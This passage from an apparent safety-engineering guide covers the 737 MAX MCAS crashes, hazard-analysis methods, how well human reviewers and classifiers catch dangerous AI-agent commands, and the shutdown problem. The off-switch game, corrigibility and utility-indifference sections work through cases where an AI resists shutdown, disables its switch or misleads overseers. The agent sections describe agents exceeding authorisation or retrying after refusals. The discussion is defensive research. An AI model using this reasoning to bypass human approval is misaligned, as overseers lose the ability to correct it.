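Boeing used an engineering flight simulator to test how pilots responded when the stabilizer moved as fast and for as long as MCAS would move it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and noticed the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to evaluate their response regardless of the underlying cause, but the test represented only failures with no other symptoms.

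A false angle-of-attack reading sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and triggers alerts that the captain's and first officer's instruments show different speeds and altitudes. Pilots respond to a stall by lowering the nose, so the stick shaker misled them about the actual danger.

The test also affected the rest of the design. Boeing expected pilots to respond in time, so it rated the hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Manufacturers use these ratings to decide how strict the requirements for equipment, procedures and training should be. If Boeing overestimated the pilots, it would also set those requirements too low.

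Three crews faced this failure. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the stabilizer motor after several nose-down movements. When he turned the motor back on, the problem returned, so he switched the motor off again. The crew worked through three checklists and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. On the next flight, a different crew kept correcting with the trim switches while MCAS moved the stabilizer about once every 18 seconds, but they didn't fully counter the last few movements.

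The Ethiopian crew apparently used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and they had to keep pulling on the column. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests the motor was connected again. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down.

Investigators disagreed about how much of this to attribute to the crew. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) focused only on MCAS as the probable cause, according to the flight-tracking service Flightradar24. The NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, in comments quoted in Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. It also pointed out that Boeing had sent information about MCAS to every operator of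 the aircraft four months earlier. Aviation Week notes that regulators had ordered airlines to give pilots Boeing's instructions but had not required formal training.

The NTSB may be right that recovery was possible, but the coverage claim depended on how reliably ordinary crews would recover. None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, and the one that landed safely worked out what to do only after several nose-down movements. Three flights, two of them known because they crashed, are far too few to estimate a success rate, but they do show that a trained crew's immediate response could not be taken for granted.

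Indonesian investigators told the victims' families that Boeing's assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines but "turned out to be incorrect", according to The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019). The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider all the alerts that could accompany a failure when they assume that pilots will respond correctly.

Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree and only once in response to a false reading. Pilots can always overcome its effect with the control column. The redesign relies much less on pilots, because they no longer have to stop repeated movements. In a statement after the Indonesian report, Boeing said that the changes would prevent the flight-control conditions in the accident "from ever happening again". Engineers can check this coverage claim too, starting with whether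 both sensors could give the same false reading.

### Finding failures with FMEA, fault trees and STPA

Boeing's simulator test left out the symptoms of a false sensor reading. Engineers use hazard analysis to find such omissions before an accident, and the three methods below do this in different ways.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts of a system. For each part, the analyst lists the ways it can fail and traces the effects of each failure up through the system. An analyst who started with "the angle-of-attack sensor reads too high" would find effects on MCAS, the stick shaker, and the speed and altitude alerts, and so would see what a realistic simulator test needs to include.

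FMEA works well for equipment whose parts and usual failures are known. Since the analyst generally considers one failure at a time, the method tends to miss combinations of failures. A system with 1,000 parts and one failure mode for each has 1,000 single failures to study, but 499,500 pairs. FMEA can also miss accidents in which every part works as specified but the specification is wrong.

A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from a hazard down to its causes. For a 737 MAX crash, an AND gate could join "MCAS trims the nose down by mistake" and "the pilots don't correct it in time". Suppose the mistaken trim happens once in 100,000 flights. If pilots fail to correct it one time in 1,000, the aircraft crashes once in 100 million flights. If they fail one time in three, it crashes once in 300,000. The tree shows that the crash rate depends on the pilots, but the analyst needs other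 evidence to determine how often they fail.

This makes fault trees useful for analyzing a serious outcome with several known causes, especially when engineers have good data on how often each occurs. But a tree can have missing branches and unjustified probabilities, as AECL's did for the Therac-25. Thomas argues in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* that fault trees also overlook flawed requirements.

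Leveson's system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst looks at who or what controls a process, which commands they give, and what feedback they receive. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides the work into four steps:

1. Define the losses and hazards to prevent.
2. Draw the control structure, including people and software.
3. Identify unsafe control actions.
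4. Work out how those actions could happen.

*Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* distinguishes four types of unsafe control action, all of which fit the 737 MAX:

- **A necessary command is missing.** The pilots don't use the cutout switches.
- **Someone or something gives an unsafe command.** MCAS trims the nose down when the angle of attack is normal.
- **A command comes too early or too late.** The pilots cut off the motor before they have brought the aircraft back into trim.
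- **A command stops too soon or lasts too long.** The pilots' correction undoes only part of what MCAS did.

In the last step, the analyst asks why a controller would do this. A controller chooses an action using a model of the process, which it updates from feedback (Thomas, 2018, *STPA intro*). A faulty reading gave MCAS the wrong feedback, and the pilots had to form their own model from several competing warnings.

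STPA works well early in a project and for systems in which software and people share control. It doesn't produce a probability, so teams need another method to decide which scenarios matter most. It also depends on the analyst drawing the right control structure. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson argues that the older tools rest on incomplete assumptions about how accidents happen. Her argument is plausible for the 737 MAX, although she developed STPA herself and the omissions are easier to see after two crashes.

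For a complex system, a team could begin with STPA, apply FMEA once it knows the parts, and draw fault trees for the most serious hazards. A small team with a simple mechanical device may need only an FMEA. The coverage claim should include the results of whichever methods the team uses, especially the side effects of a failure and the beliefs of anyone who has to respond.

### Human approval of an AI agent's actions

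An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a computer's command line, to complete multi-step tasks. Developers often rely on people to keep agents under control. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues in which 74 percent of 86 agent systems in use depended mainly on human evaluation. One common safeguard is to have a person approve each action.

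To write a coverage claim for this safeguard, a developer has to decide what could go wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's programming agent, gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent might go further than the user wanted, misunderstand the consequences, follow instructions that an attacker planted in a file or web page, or pursue a goal of its own. In one incident, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and it tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Because the job name was valid, a reviewer would have to know whose job it was to catch the mistake.

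For the earlier example of an agent that could delete a company's files, the claim might read:

> If the agent tries to delete files that someone still needs, the surrounding software holds the command before it changes any files. The reviewer sees which files the command would delete and whether a backup exists, and has three minutes to decide. If the reviewer refuses, the agent cannot delete the files another way. This assumes that there are no more than 20 requests a day and that the reviewer knows what the files are for.

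Many approval systems don't show the reviewer enough for such a claim to hold. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some products ask whether to allow an action without giving any context, and others show only the raw command, which people without technical training typically can't judge. Even a programmer may not know what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. The study covers 290 reports of agents damaging files, and user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. Users had approved actions automatically in 80 reports, and the prompt was uninformative in 31; some reports involved both.

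The wording of a request can also mislead, because an agent may describe a dangerous command in calm, reasonable terms. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) therefore recommends that the harness, the software that surrounds a model and runs its tools, show its own warning before the agent's explanation.

The reviewer has to receive the request before the agent acts, since reading a report afterwards won't restore a deleted file. The reviewer also needs time to investigate. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and each takes three minutes to check, the work takes ten hours, compared with one hour for 20 requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions so that people can concentrate on the rest.

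Finally, the reviewer must feel able to refuse, and a refusal must prevent the action. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described refusing several requests, after which the agent continued with another approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the agent was still within the intended limit. A reviewer may also feel unable to refuse because a deadline is close. The developer can block other ways to reach the same result, but only the organisation can make it acceptable for an employee to delay the work.

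### How often reviewers catch AI errors

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of an approval step. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study was measuring.

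Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected the dangerous command. Testers rejected about 17 percent of such commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts. Catching one dangerous command in seven provides some protection, but a developer would be badly wrong to assume that requiring approval prevents unwanted deletions.

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That figure is much weaker evidence of how well they review commands, because most commands are probably safe. If exactly 3 percent were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent. The planted command is better evidence because the researchers knew whether it should be approved.

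The study has two important limitations. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a mistake. Anthropic also used the results to support replacing manual approval with an automatic classifier, a model that judges whether each command is safe. An independent study of people working on their own code could produce a higher figure.

The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It missed 116, and people caught only six of those, so adding a human reviewer would have raised the total only to 943. The classifier's catch rate can be lower for other failures. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic found that it missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. It often recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. The classifier therefore needs its own coverage claim.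 Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to systems in use.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment on why reviewers miss errors even when they try to check. In it, 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied checks but had a hidden defect. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 usable attempts at these two tasks, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 attempts where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

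Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but often by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's billing program ignored refunds. Testing more charges without refunds couldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

The misses divide up as follows:

| What happened | Missed defects |
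|---|---|
| Relied only on the supplied checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks | 23 |
| Tested a relevant requirement, but not the faulty one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In 29 of the 43 misses, participants never tested anything specific to the task's requirements. Telling them to check more carefully might not have helped unless they also knew what to check. Those who fixed the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed it averaged 5.8, though some of the extra time probably went into the repair.

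Participants improved from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, after they had seen their results. A visible error also seemed to make them more alert, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible error, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second result comes from six people, and the catch rate varied from 8 to 75 percent between tasks, so both results are weak evidence about other kinds of work.

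A better display may help reviewers, but it can also make them too confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each of 12 people, with an agent that browses the web. In one task, the agent had to compare the prices of annual aquarium passes and daily tickets. On six attempts it couldn't find the child's price and estimated one instead, and only three participants noticed.

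The researchers then tried different summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognised 39 percent of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent when shown a written explanation linked to screenshots, and 65 percent when shown a list of requirements and assumptions. Each summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Several people accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

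In the last study, the researchers built a new interface around requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster than with the original display, but their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Someone who judged this interface by speed or users' confidence would have thought it a clear success.

These experiments used artificial tasks, which *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) identifies as a common weakness in research on oversight. They also measured different things, so averaging 13.6, 39 and 65 percent would be meaningless. A developer needs a figure for its own reviewers, requests and workload. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes getting this figure by putting known bad cases into the approval stream and counting how many the reviewers catch at their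 normal workload. This is a challenge test, and the coverage claim determines which cases to include.

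## Check the reasoning behind the design: the AI off switch

A coverage claim can be clear and testable and still rest on a faulty argument. The next step is to examine the argument that the design principle prevents the failure. Engineers can do this before they have built anything to test.

A much-discussed case in AI is a system that resists being switched off. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay on, even without a survival instinct, because it usually achieves less of that goal once someone turns it off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A capable enough system might therefore disable its off switch or mislead the people who could press it.

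Researchers disagree about how likely this is. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that a mathematical result about most possible goals reveals little about how a particular agent will behave. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) presents an opposing argument that, under certain conditions, an agent that thinks it can do more good by staying on will choose to prevent shutdown.

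One proposed way to keep an AI system from resisting shutdown is to make it uncertain about what people want. If it is trying to help someone but doesn't know exactly what she wants, her decision to switch it off is evidence that it was about to do something bad for her. The reasoning takes the same four steps as before: a system could resist shutdown, uncertainty removes its reason to resist, this system is uncertain, and so it will let people switch it off. In this case, the second step has a mathematical proof.

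### The off-switch game

The proof comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, who model the problem as a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action. It wants the human to get as much value as possible, but it doesn't know how much the action is worth to her. It moves first and has three options:

- **Act.** The robot bypasses the human and carries out the action, whatever that turns out to be worth.
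- **Switch itself off.** This is worth 0.
- **Wait.** The robot tells the human what it plans to do. She either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

If the robot waits and the human never makes a mistake, she allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad. Waiting is then worth

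0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does better by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, if the human makes no mistakes, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The result depends on the human's decision giving the robot information. Suppose lightning, rather than the human, had a 0.3 probability of switching the robot off. Exposing itself to the lightning would be worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, which is less than acting at once. The robot would therefore protect itself from lightning, even though it lets the human switch it off.

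People do make mistakes, however. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2 only while e is below 0.4. If she errs half the time, waiting is worth 1, so the robot acts without her. That can be the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't let a toddler switch it off on the way to preschool.

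The limit of 0.4 equals the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. The same is true for any confidence above one half when the stakes are +10 and −10, so the robot waits only if it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than it is:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a faultless human | Human error rate at which waiting stops being better |
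|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In the last row, any chance of human error removes the robot's reason to wait. This is also true if the robot is certain but wrong, which is when people most need the off switch. Suppose the action is really worth −10 and the human correctly reaches for the switch. The robot is certain that the action is worth +10, so it treats her decision as a mistake.

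A designer can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that knows nothing about what people want is not much use to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the robot's uncertainty has to be accurate, since people will find an overconfident robot hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

The kind of mistake the human makes also matters. In the original model, she errs less often when more is at stake. She allows an action worth U with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more erratic choices. With β = 10, she is wrong 27 percent of the time when the action would gain or lose 10 points, but 48 percent when it would gain or lose 1. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and works out what the robot will do for any pattern of beliefs and errors.

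A proof that the robot won't interfere with its off switch doesn't establish that the switch prevents harm, because the human may approve almost everything. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, 86.4 percent of testers approved a dangerous command. If the human in the game allows bad actions at that rate and never refuses a good one, waiting is worth 6 − 0.864 × 4 = 2.54. The robot still has a reason to leave the switch alone, but the human lets 86 percent of the bad actions through.

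### Uncertainty about the wrong thing

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues objected to this approach in *Corrigibility* (2015), a year before the off-switch game appeared. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. They imagine a system meant to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by telling it they are dissatisfied. The system would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) makes a similar point with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is.

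*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a worked example of this kind of objection. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In CIRL, a system learns a person's goals while helping her. In the example, an AI system chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The value of the risky action depends on a fact that only the human knows, and the system correctly gives that fact a probability of one half. But there is a 10 percent chance that a programmer wrote "+" instead of "−" in the formula the system uses to value the risky action.

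| | Safe action | Risky action, true value | Risky action, value with the sign error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact is false | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Fact is true | 1 | −50 | 54 |

A system with the correct formula has good reason to listen to the human, because her instructions reveal whether the risky action would be a disaster. A system with the sign error prefers the risky action in both rows, so nothing she tells it can change its choice. If it learns from her that the fact is true, it values the risky action even more.

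The disaster happens when the formula is wrong and the fact is true, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. It contributes −2.5 to the expected value. Even if the system earned the maximum of 2 in every other case, the total would be 1.9 − 2.5 = −0.6, so people would be better off without it. Letting the human order a shutdown doesn't help, because a system with the faulty formula also has no reason to obey that order.

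Carey then changes the system so that it always shuts down when told to, regardless of its calculations. The human can now ask for the safe action every time and order a shutdown if the system starts the risky one. The human gets 1 when the formula is correct and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But this protection also disappears if the system can reach its goal in a way that the shutdown command doesn't stop.

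None of this contradicts the theorem, which assumes that the system has correct beliefs about what the human values. Carey argues that people want an off switch for cases where something they relied on turns out to be wrong. If designers relied only on the system's uncertainty for this protection, they would have to make the system uncertain about everything that could matter, and Carey thinks the necessary calculations would be intractable.

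A check on the system's beliefs can miss the same error. In one proposal Carey discusses, the system follows orders for a trial period while it compares them with its predictions. If the predictions are poor, it keeps following orders from then on. But if its software mistakenly records "shut down" and "carry on" as the same action, the predictions will look perfect, and after the trial period the system may carry on every time someone tells it to shut down.

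Carey chose the numbers to make the failure easy to see. If the sign error had a probability of 1 percent, the disaster would contribute only −0.25, and people would come out ahead even without an off switch. The example shows that the failure can return, but not how often real systems would contain such an error.

### A human who knows less than the system

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. Russell co-wrote both papers.

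Their main example is an assistant that runs code to delete a user's files. The user's operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The code is equally likely to suit the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
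| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks first. Agreeing would be worth an average of −1 to a user with version 1.0, so she refuses, and an average of +2 to a user with version 2.0, so she agrees. Since each version is equally likely, always asking is worth an average of 1.

They can do better if the assistant runs old code without asking, which is worth 1 on average, and asks only about new code. If the user knows this, she can infer from a request that the code is new. She then refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, which is worth 2.5 on average. The overall average is (1 + 2.5) / 2 = 1.75. The best policy therefore has the assistant act without asking her half the time, even though she never makes a mistake and they both want the same thing.

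Skipping the user's approval is a problem even when she benefits. She can't see what kind of code it is, so she can't tell whether the assistant skipped her approval for a good reason or a bad one.

If the assistant can tell the user everything it knows, there is a best policy in which it always asks, and that policy is worth 2 in this example. Giving her only some of the missing information can make the assistant ask less. In a version of the example with three operating systems, the assistant always asks when the user sees only the first digit of her version number. When she sees the full number, the assistant asks about only one of the two kinds of code under the best policy. The extra information allows a better division of labour, which in this case involves less asking. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which letting the assistant send one more message changes it from always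 waiting to almost never waiting.

A developer who improves what a reviewer can see should therefore not assume that the system will now defer to the reviewer more often.

### Making a system indifferent to shutdown

An older principle is to make the system indifferent to whether anyone switches it off. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. An AI that cared whether it was destroyed would try to take control of the detonator or the person, while an indifferent AI would have no reason to.

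Soares and colleagues tested this idea against five requirements:

1. The system shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent this.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. It builds other systems only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it does its normal job.

A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't meet these requirements. Suppose the system expects to earn 10 points from its normal job. If it gets 3 points for shutting down, it gains 7 by preventing the button press. If it gets 15, it gains 5 by causing the press, and it might misbehave on purpose to do so. A reward of exactly 10 would remove both incentives, but only until the value of the job changed.

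The solution is to adjust the reward continually. When someone presses the button, the system gets its usual reward for shutting down plus a correction:

correction = (expected value of the job if nobody presses the button) − (expected reward for shutting down if someone does)

The two cases then have the same expected value, whatever the system has done so far. Soares and colleagues prove that such a system shuts down when told to and won't give up anything to change the chance of a button press. They also find two ways it goes wrong.

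In one example, the system is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. With a little extra work, it could make the machines stop when someone presses the button. It won't do any extra work for this, because the correction makes up for whatever the system would lose in a bad shutdown. The system therefore fails the fourth requirement.

In the other, the system earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin land has an expected value of 5. The system can also build a small arm that presses its own button when the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value if nobody presses it is 10, and the correction makes a button press worth 10 as well. The system therefore calculates that building the arm raises the expected value from 5 to 10, even though the coin is no more likely to land heads.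 This breaks the third requirement.

Soares and colleagues thought that calculating the expected values differently might fix the coin problem, but that the machinery problem would be harder to fix. Armstrong's own version avoids the machinery problem, but a system using it can act as if it had false beliefs and take bad gambles. Carey found another weakness in a simple version of indifference. The system leaves the off switch alone if avoiding it would leave the system slightly worse off, but not if the system would gain slightly, for example by using the switch's parts for something else.

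### Replies and later proposals

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented the game as a deliberately simple model and left wrong beliefs for future work. They also pointed out that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide. In the earlier example, if the other source is wrong with probability d, using it is worth 6 − 10d. The robot will bypass the human whenever d is smaller than e, so it has less reason to wait as it gets better at learning about people in other ways.

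Some researchers see this as a reasonable trade. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Milli and colleagues showed in 2017 that when people make mistakes, a system that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows every instruction. This is a good argument for not giving the toddler a switch, but a weaker one for withholding a last-resort switch, because people would use it when the system was wrong about their preferences.

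*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) identifies two more premises that could be false. A system might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain that it will learn what people prefer.

Several later proposals try to do without one of the premises. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to a system that is already trying to satisfy a person's preferences, and that nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that the system accepts changes to that goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives safety its own set of objectives, an approach that doesn't require the system to be uncertain about people's preferences. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes this approach as lexicographic, which means that a lower-ranked objective counts only when the higher ones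 are tied.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an AI system the goal of being shut down. If the system escaped human control and reached its own off switch, it would press the switch. Soares and colleagues had warned that such a system might manipulate or threaten people into switching it off. The paper acknowledges this problem but argues that it isn't so serious.

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley instead asks what makes the problem hard. He looks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that agents that meet some conditions that seem innocent will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even to their own detriment. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* lists six assumptions behind one of his arguments, such as that the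 agent's preferences don't depend on which other options are available. Anyone who wants an agent that leaves the button alone can look for an assumption that the agent could violate.

Thornley has proposed dropping the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. His agent would have no preference between shutting down early and shutting down late, but it would still prefer good results to bad ones when the shutdown time was the same. This gap in its preferences differs from indifference. An extra dollar of pay decides the matter for someone who is indifferent between two jobs, but it may make no difference to someone who can't compare them. Carey's indifferent system avoided its off switch for a tiny gain, and an agent with such a gap would therefore not do the same. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines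 such gaps with uncertainty about what people want.

These proposals rest on premises too. For example, ranking safety above everything else helps only if the designers have described safety correctly and the finished system follows the ranking.

### Negate each premise

The critics of the off-switch game all did much the same thing. They took a premise, assumed that it was false, and checked whether the system went back to resisting shutdown. Engineers can do this with any design argument:

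1. List everything that must be true for the safeguard to work.
2. Suppose that one item is false and leave the others unchanged.
3. Work through the argument again and see whether the failure returns.
4. Repeat this for each item.

For the off-switch game, with an action worth +10 or −10 and a confidence of 60 percent, the results are:

| Premise | Negation | Does the robot bypass the human? |
|---|---|---|
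| The robot is trying to benefit the human | It has a different goal | It may, because her decision is no longer a guide to that goal |
| It is unsure whether the action is good | It is certain of +10 | Yes, if she ever makes mistakes |
| Its uncertainty covers the designers' errors | Its formula contains a sign error | Yes, in Carey's example |
| The human usually chooses correctly | She is wrong more than 40% of the time | Yes |
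| She knows everything the robot knows | She knows only part of it | Sometimes, even if she never makes mistakes |
| Asking her costs nothing | It costs more than 4 points | Yes, even if she never makes mistakes |
| Only she can reveal what the action is worth | Another source is wrong less often | Yes |

It is easy to overlook the off-switch game's premise that nothing is lost by asking the human. In practice, her time costs money and the work stops while she decides. Garber and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Freedman and Gleave that the game's main conclusions require this premise. The more confident the robot is, the smaller the loss needed to make it act alone. At 99 percent confidence, waiting for a faultless human gains only 0.1 points, so the robot acts alone if asking loses more than that.

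Two slightly wrong premises can also cause a failure that neither would cause alone. If the human errs 35 percent of the time, waiting is worth 2.5 points, which is still more than acting is worth. If she never errs but asking her subtracts 1 point, waiting is worth 5. If she errs 35 percent of the time and asking her subtracts 1 point, waiting is worth 6 − 3.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the robot acts without her. Seven premises make 21 pairs, so a team can check every pair for an argument this simple. For a longer argument, it can start with the premises it trusts least.

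When the failure returns, the team has to decide what to do about that premise. It may be able to measure the premise, as Anthropic did with the error rate of people who approve commands, change the design so that the premise no longer matters, or add a safeguard that works when the premise is false. Nobody can reliably confirm that an advanced system is trying to benefit people, so a team that relies on that premise also needs a way to stop the system if the premise is false.

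If an analyst at AECL in 1983 had negated the company's assumption about programming errors and supposed that the Therac-25's software could leave the turntable in the wrong place, the analyst would have seen at once that an overdose was possible. AECL's analysts had stated their assumption, and negating premises works only when someone has written them down. Writing an argument as mathematics helps people notice unstated premises, because they can't complete the calculation until every quantity has a value or a definition.

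### What a formal proof leaves out

In formal verification, programmers use a computer to check a proof that a program meets its specification. The specification describes what the program must do and what the programmers assume about its surroundings, such as the network and the disk.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in three programs that had such proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay consistent with one another, even if some crash or messages go missing. The rules, or protocols, that these computers follow are notoriously hard to program correctly.

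The researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified program to the operating system. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. They found no protocol bugs, although they searched specifically for them and spent more than eight months on the study. Mature systems without proofs had many protocol bugs, so the proofs seem to have worked very well for the part they covered.

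Most of the shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions about the environment the code ran in. Verdi relied on a single network read to return a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part of the request had arrived. Chapar relied on the network being reliable, but sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. When Verdi saved a new snapshot of its data, it erased the old one first, so a crash at the wrong moment destroyed both. Verdi's proof didn't cover memory use, and code generated from a verified part of the system ran out of memory when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

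Bugs in the verification tools could make them accept incorrect programs, and bugs in the specifications had a similar effect. For example, IronFleet contained code to ensure that a repeated request was carried out only once. The researchers changed seven lines to disable this protection and ran the verifier again, and the program still passed. Without the protection, a request to add 1 to a counter could add 2 if the network delivered it twice.

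IronFleet's developers replied that they knew the specification didn't include this guarantee and that their definition of correctness didn't require it. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Fonseca and colleagues still count it as a bug because applications generally expect the guarantee. Either way, a customer who heard that the program was "verified" could easily have assumed that the proof covered repeated requests. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, lecture notes on the paper, warns that a specification can promise too little or too much.

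Fonseca and colleagues recommend "negative testing", in which someone deliberately breaks the program and checks whether verification then fails. This applies the method of negating premises to the proof itself. If the proof still succeeds after a developer removes a protection, it was never evidence that the protection worked. The researchers also wrote tests for the connections between verified and unverified code, and their full set of tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

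The study covered only three systems, all research prototypes, and nobody knows how many bugs the researchers missed. The bug counts are therefore weak evidence of how common such bugs are elsewhere. The locations of the bugs are more informative, because most were in interface code that was only a few hundred lines long.

Carey's preferred solution to the shutdown problem is a simple module, with code short enough to verify, that watches for shutdown commands and overrides the rest of the system. He thinks it could probably be combined with a system that learns what people want. A proof could show that the module sends a stop signal whenever it receives a shutdown command. The engineers would still have to check that the command reaches the module, that the signal reaches everything the system controls, and that the system cannot keep working after the signal arrives.

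## Check whether several safeguards can fail together

A team that doesn't fully trust one safeguard often adds another. The second is useful only if it still works when the first has failed, so the team has to find out what could make both fail.

### Redundancy and independence

A second relief valve on a boiler is an example of redundancy. Defence in depth can also use protections that work in different ways and at different points, such as a thermostat, a relief valve and a wall between the boiler and the operator.

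Suppose that a safeguard fails on 1 demand in 100. If a second one is equally reliable and independent of the first, both fail on

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

of demands, or 1 in 10,000. Two safeguards are independent if knowing that one has failed doesn't change the chance that the other fails. Without independence, the multiplication is wrong. If the second safeguard always fails when the first does, the pair fails on 1 demand in 100, and the second one was a waste of money.

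A common-cause failure happens when one shared cause makes several safeguards fail. For example, hard water can leave scale in both of a boiler's relief valves. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on such failures, starting with a US reactor safety study in 1975.

### The beta factor

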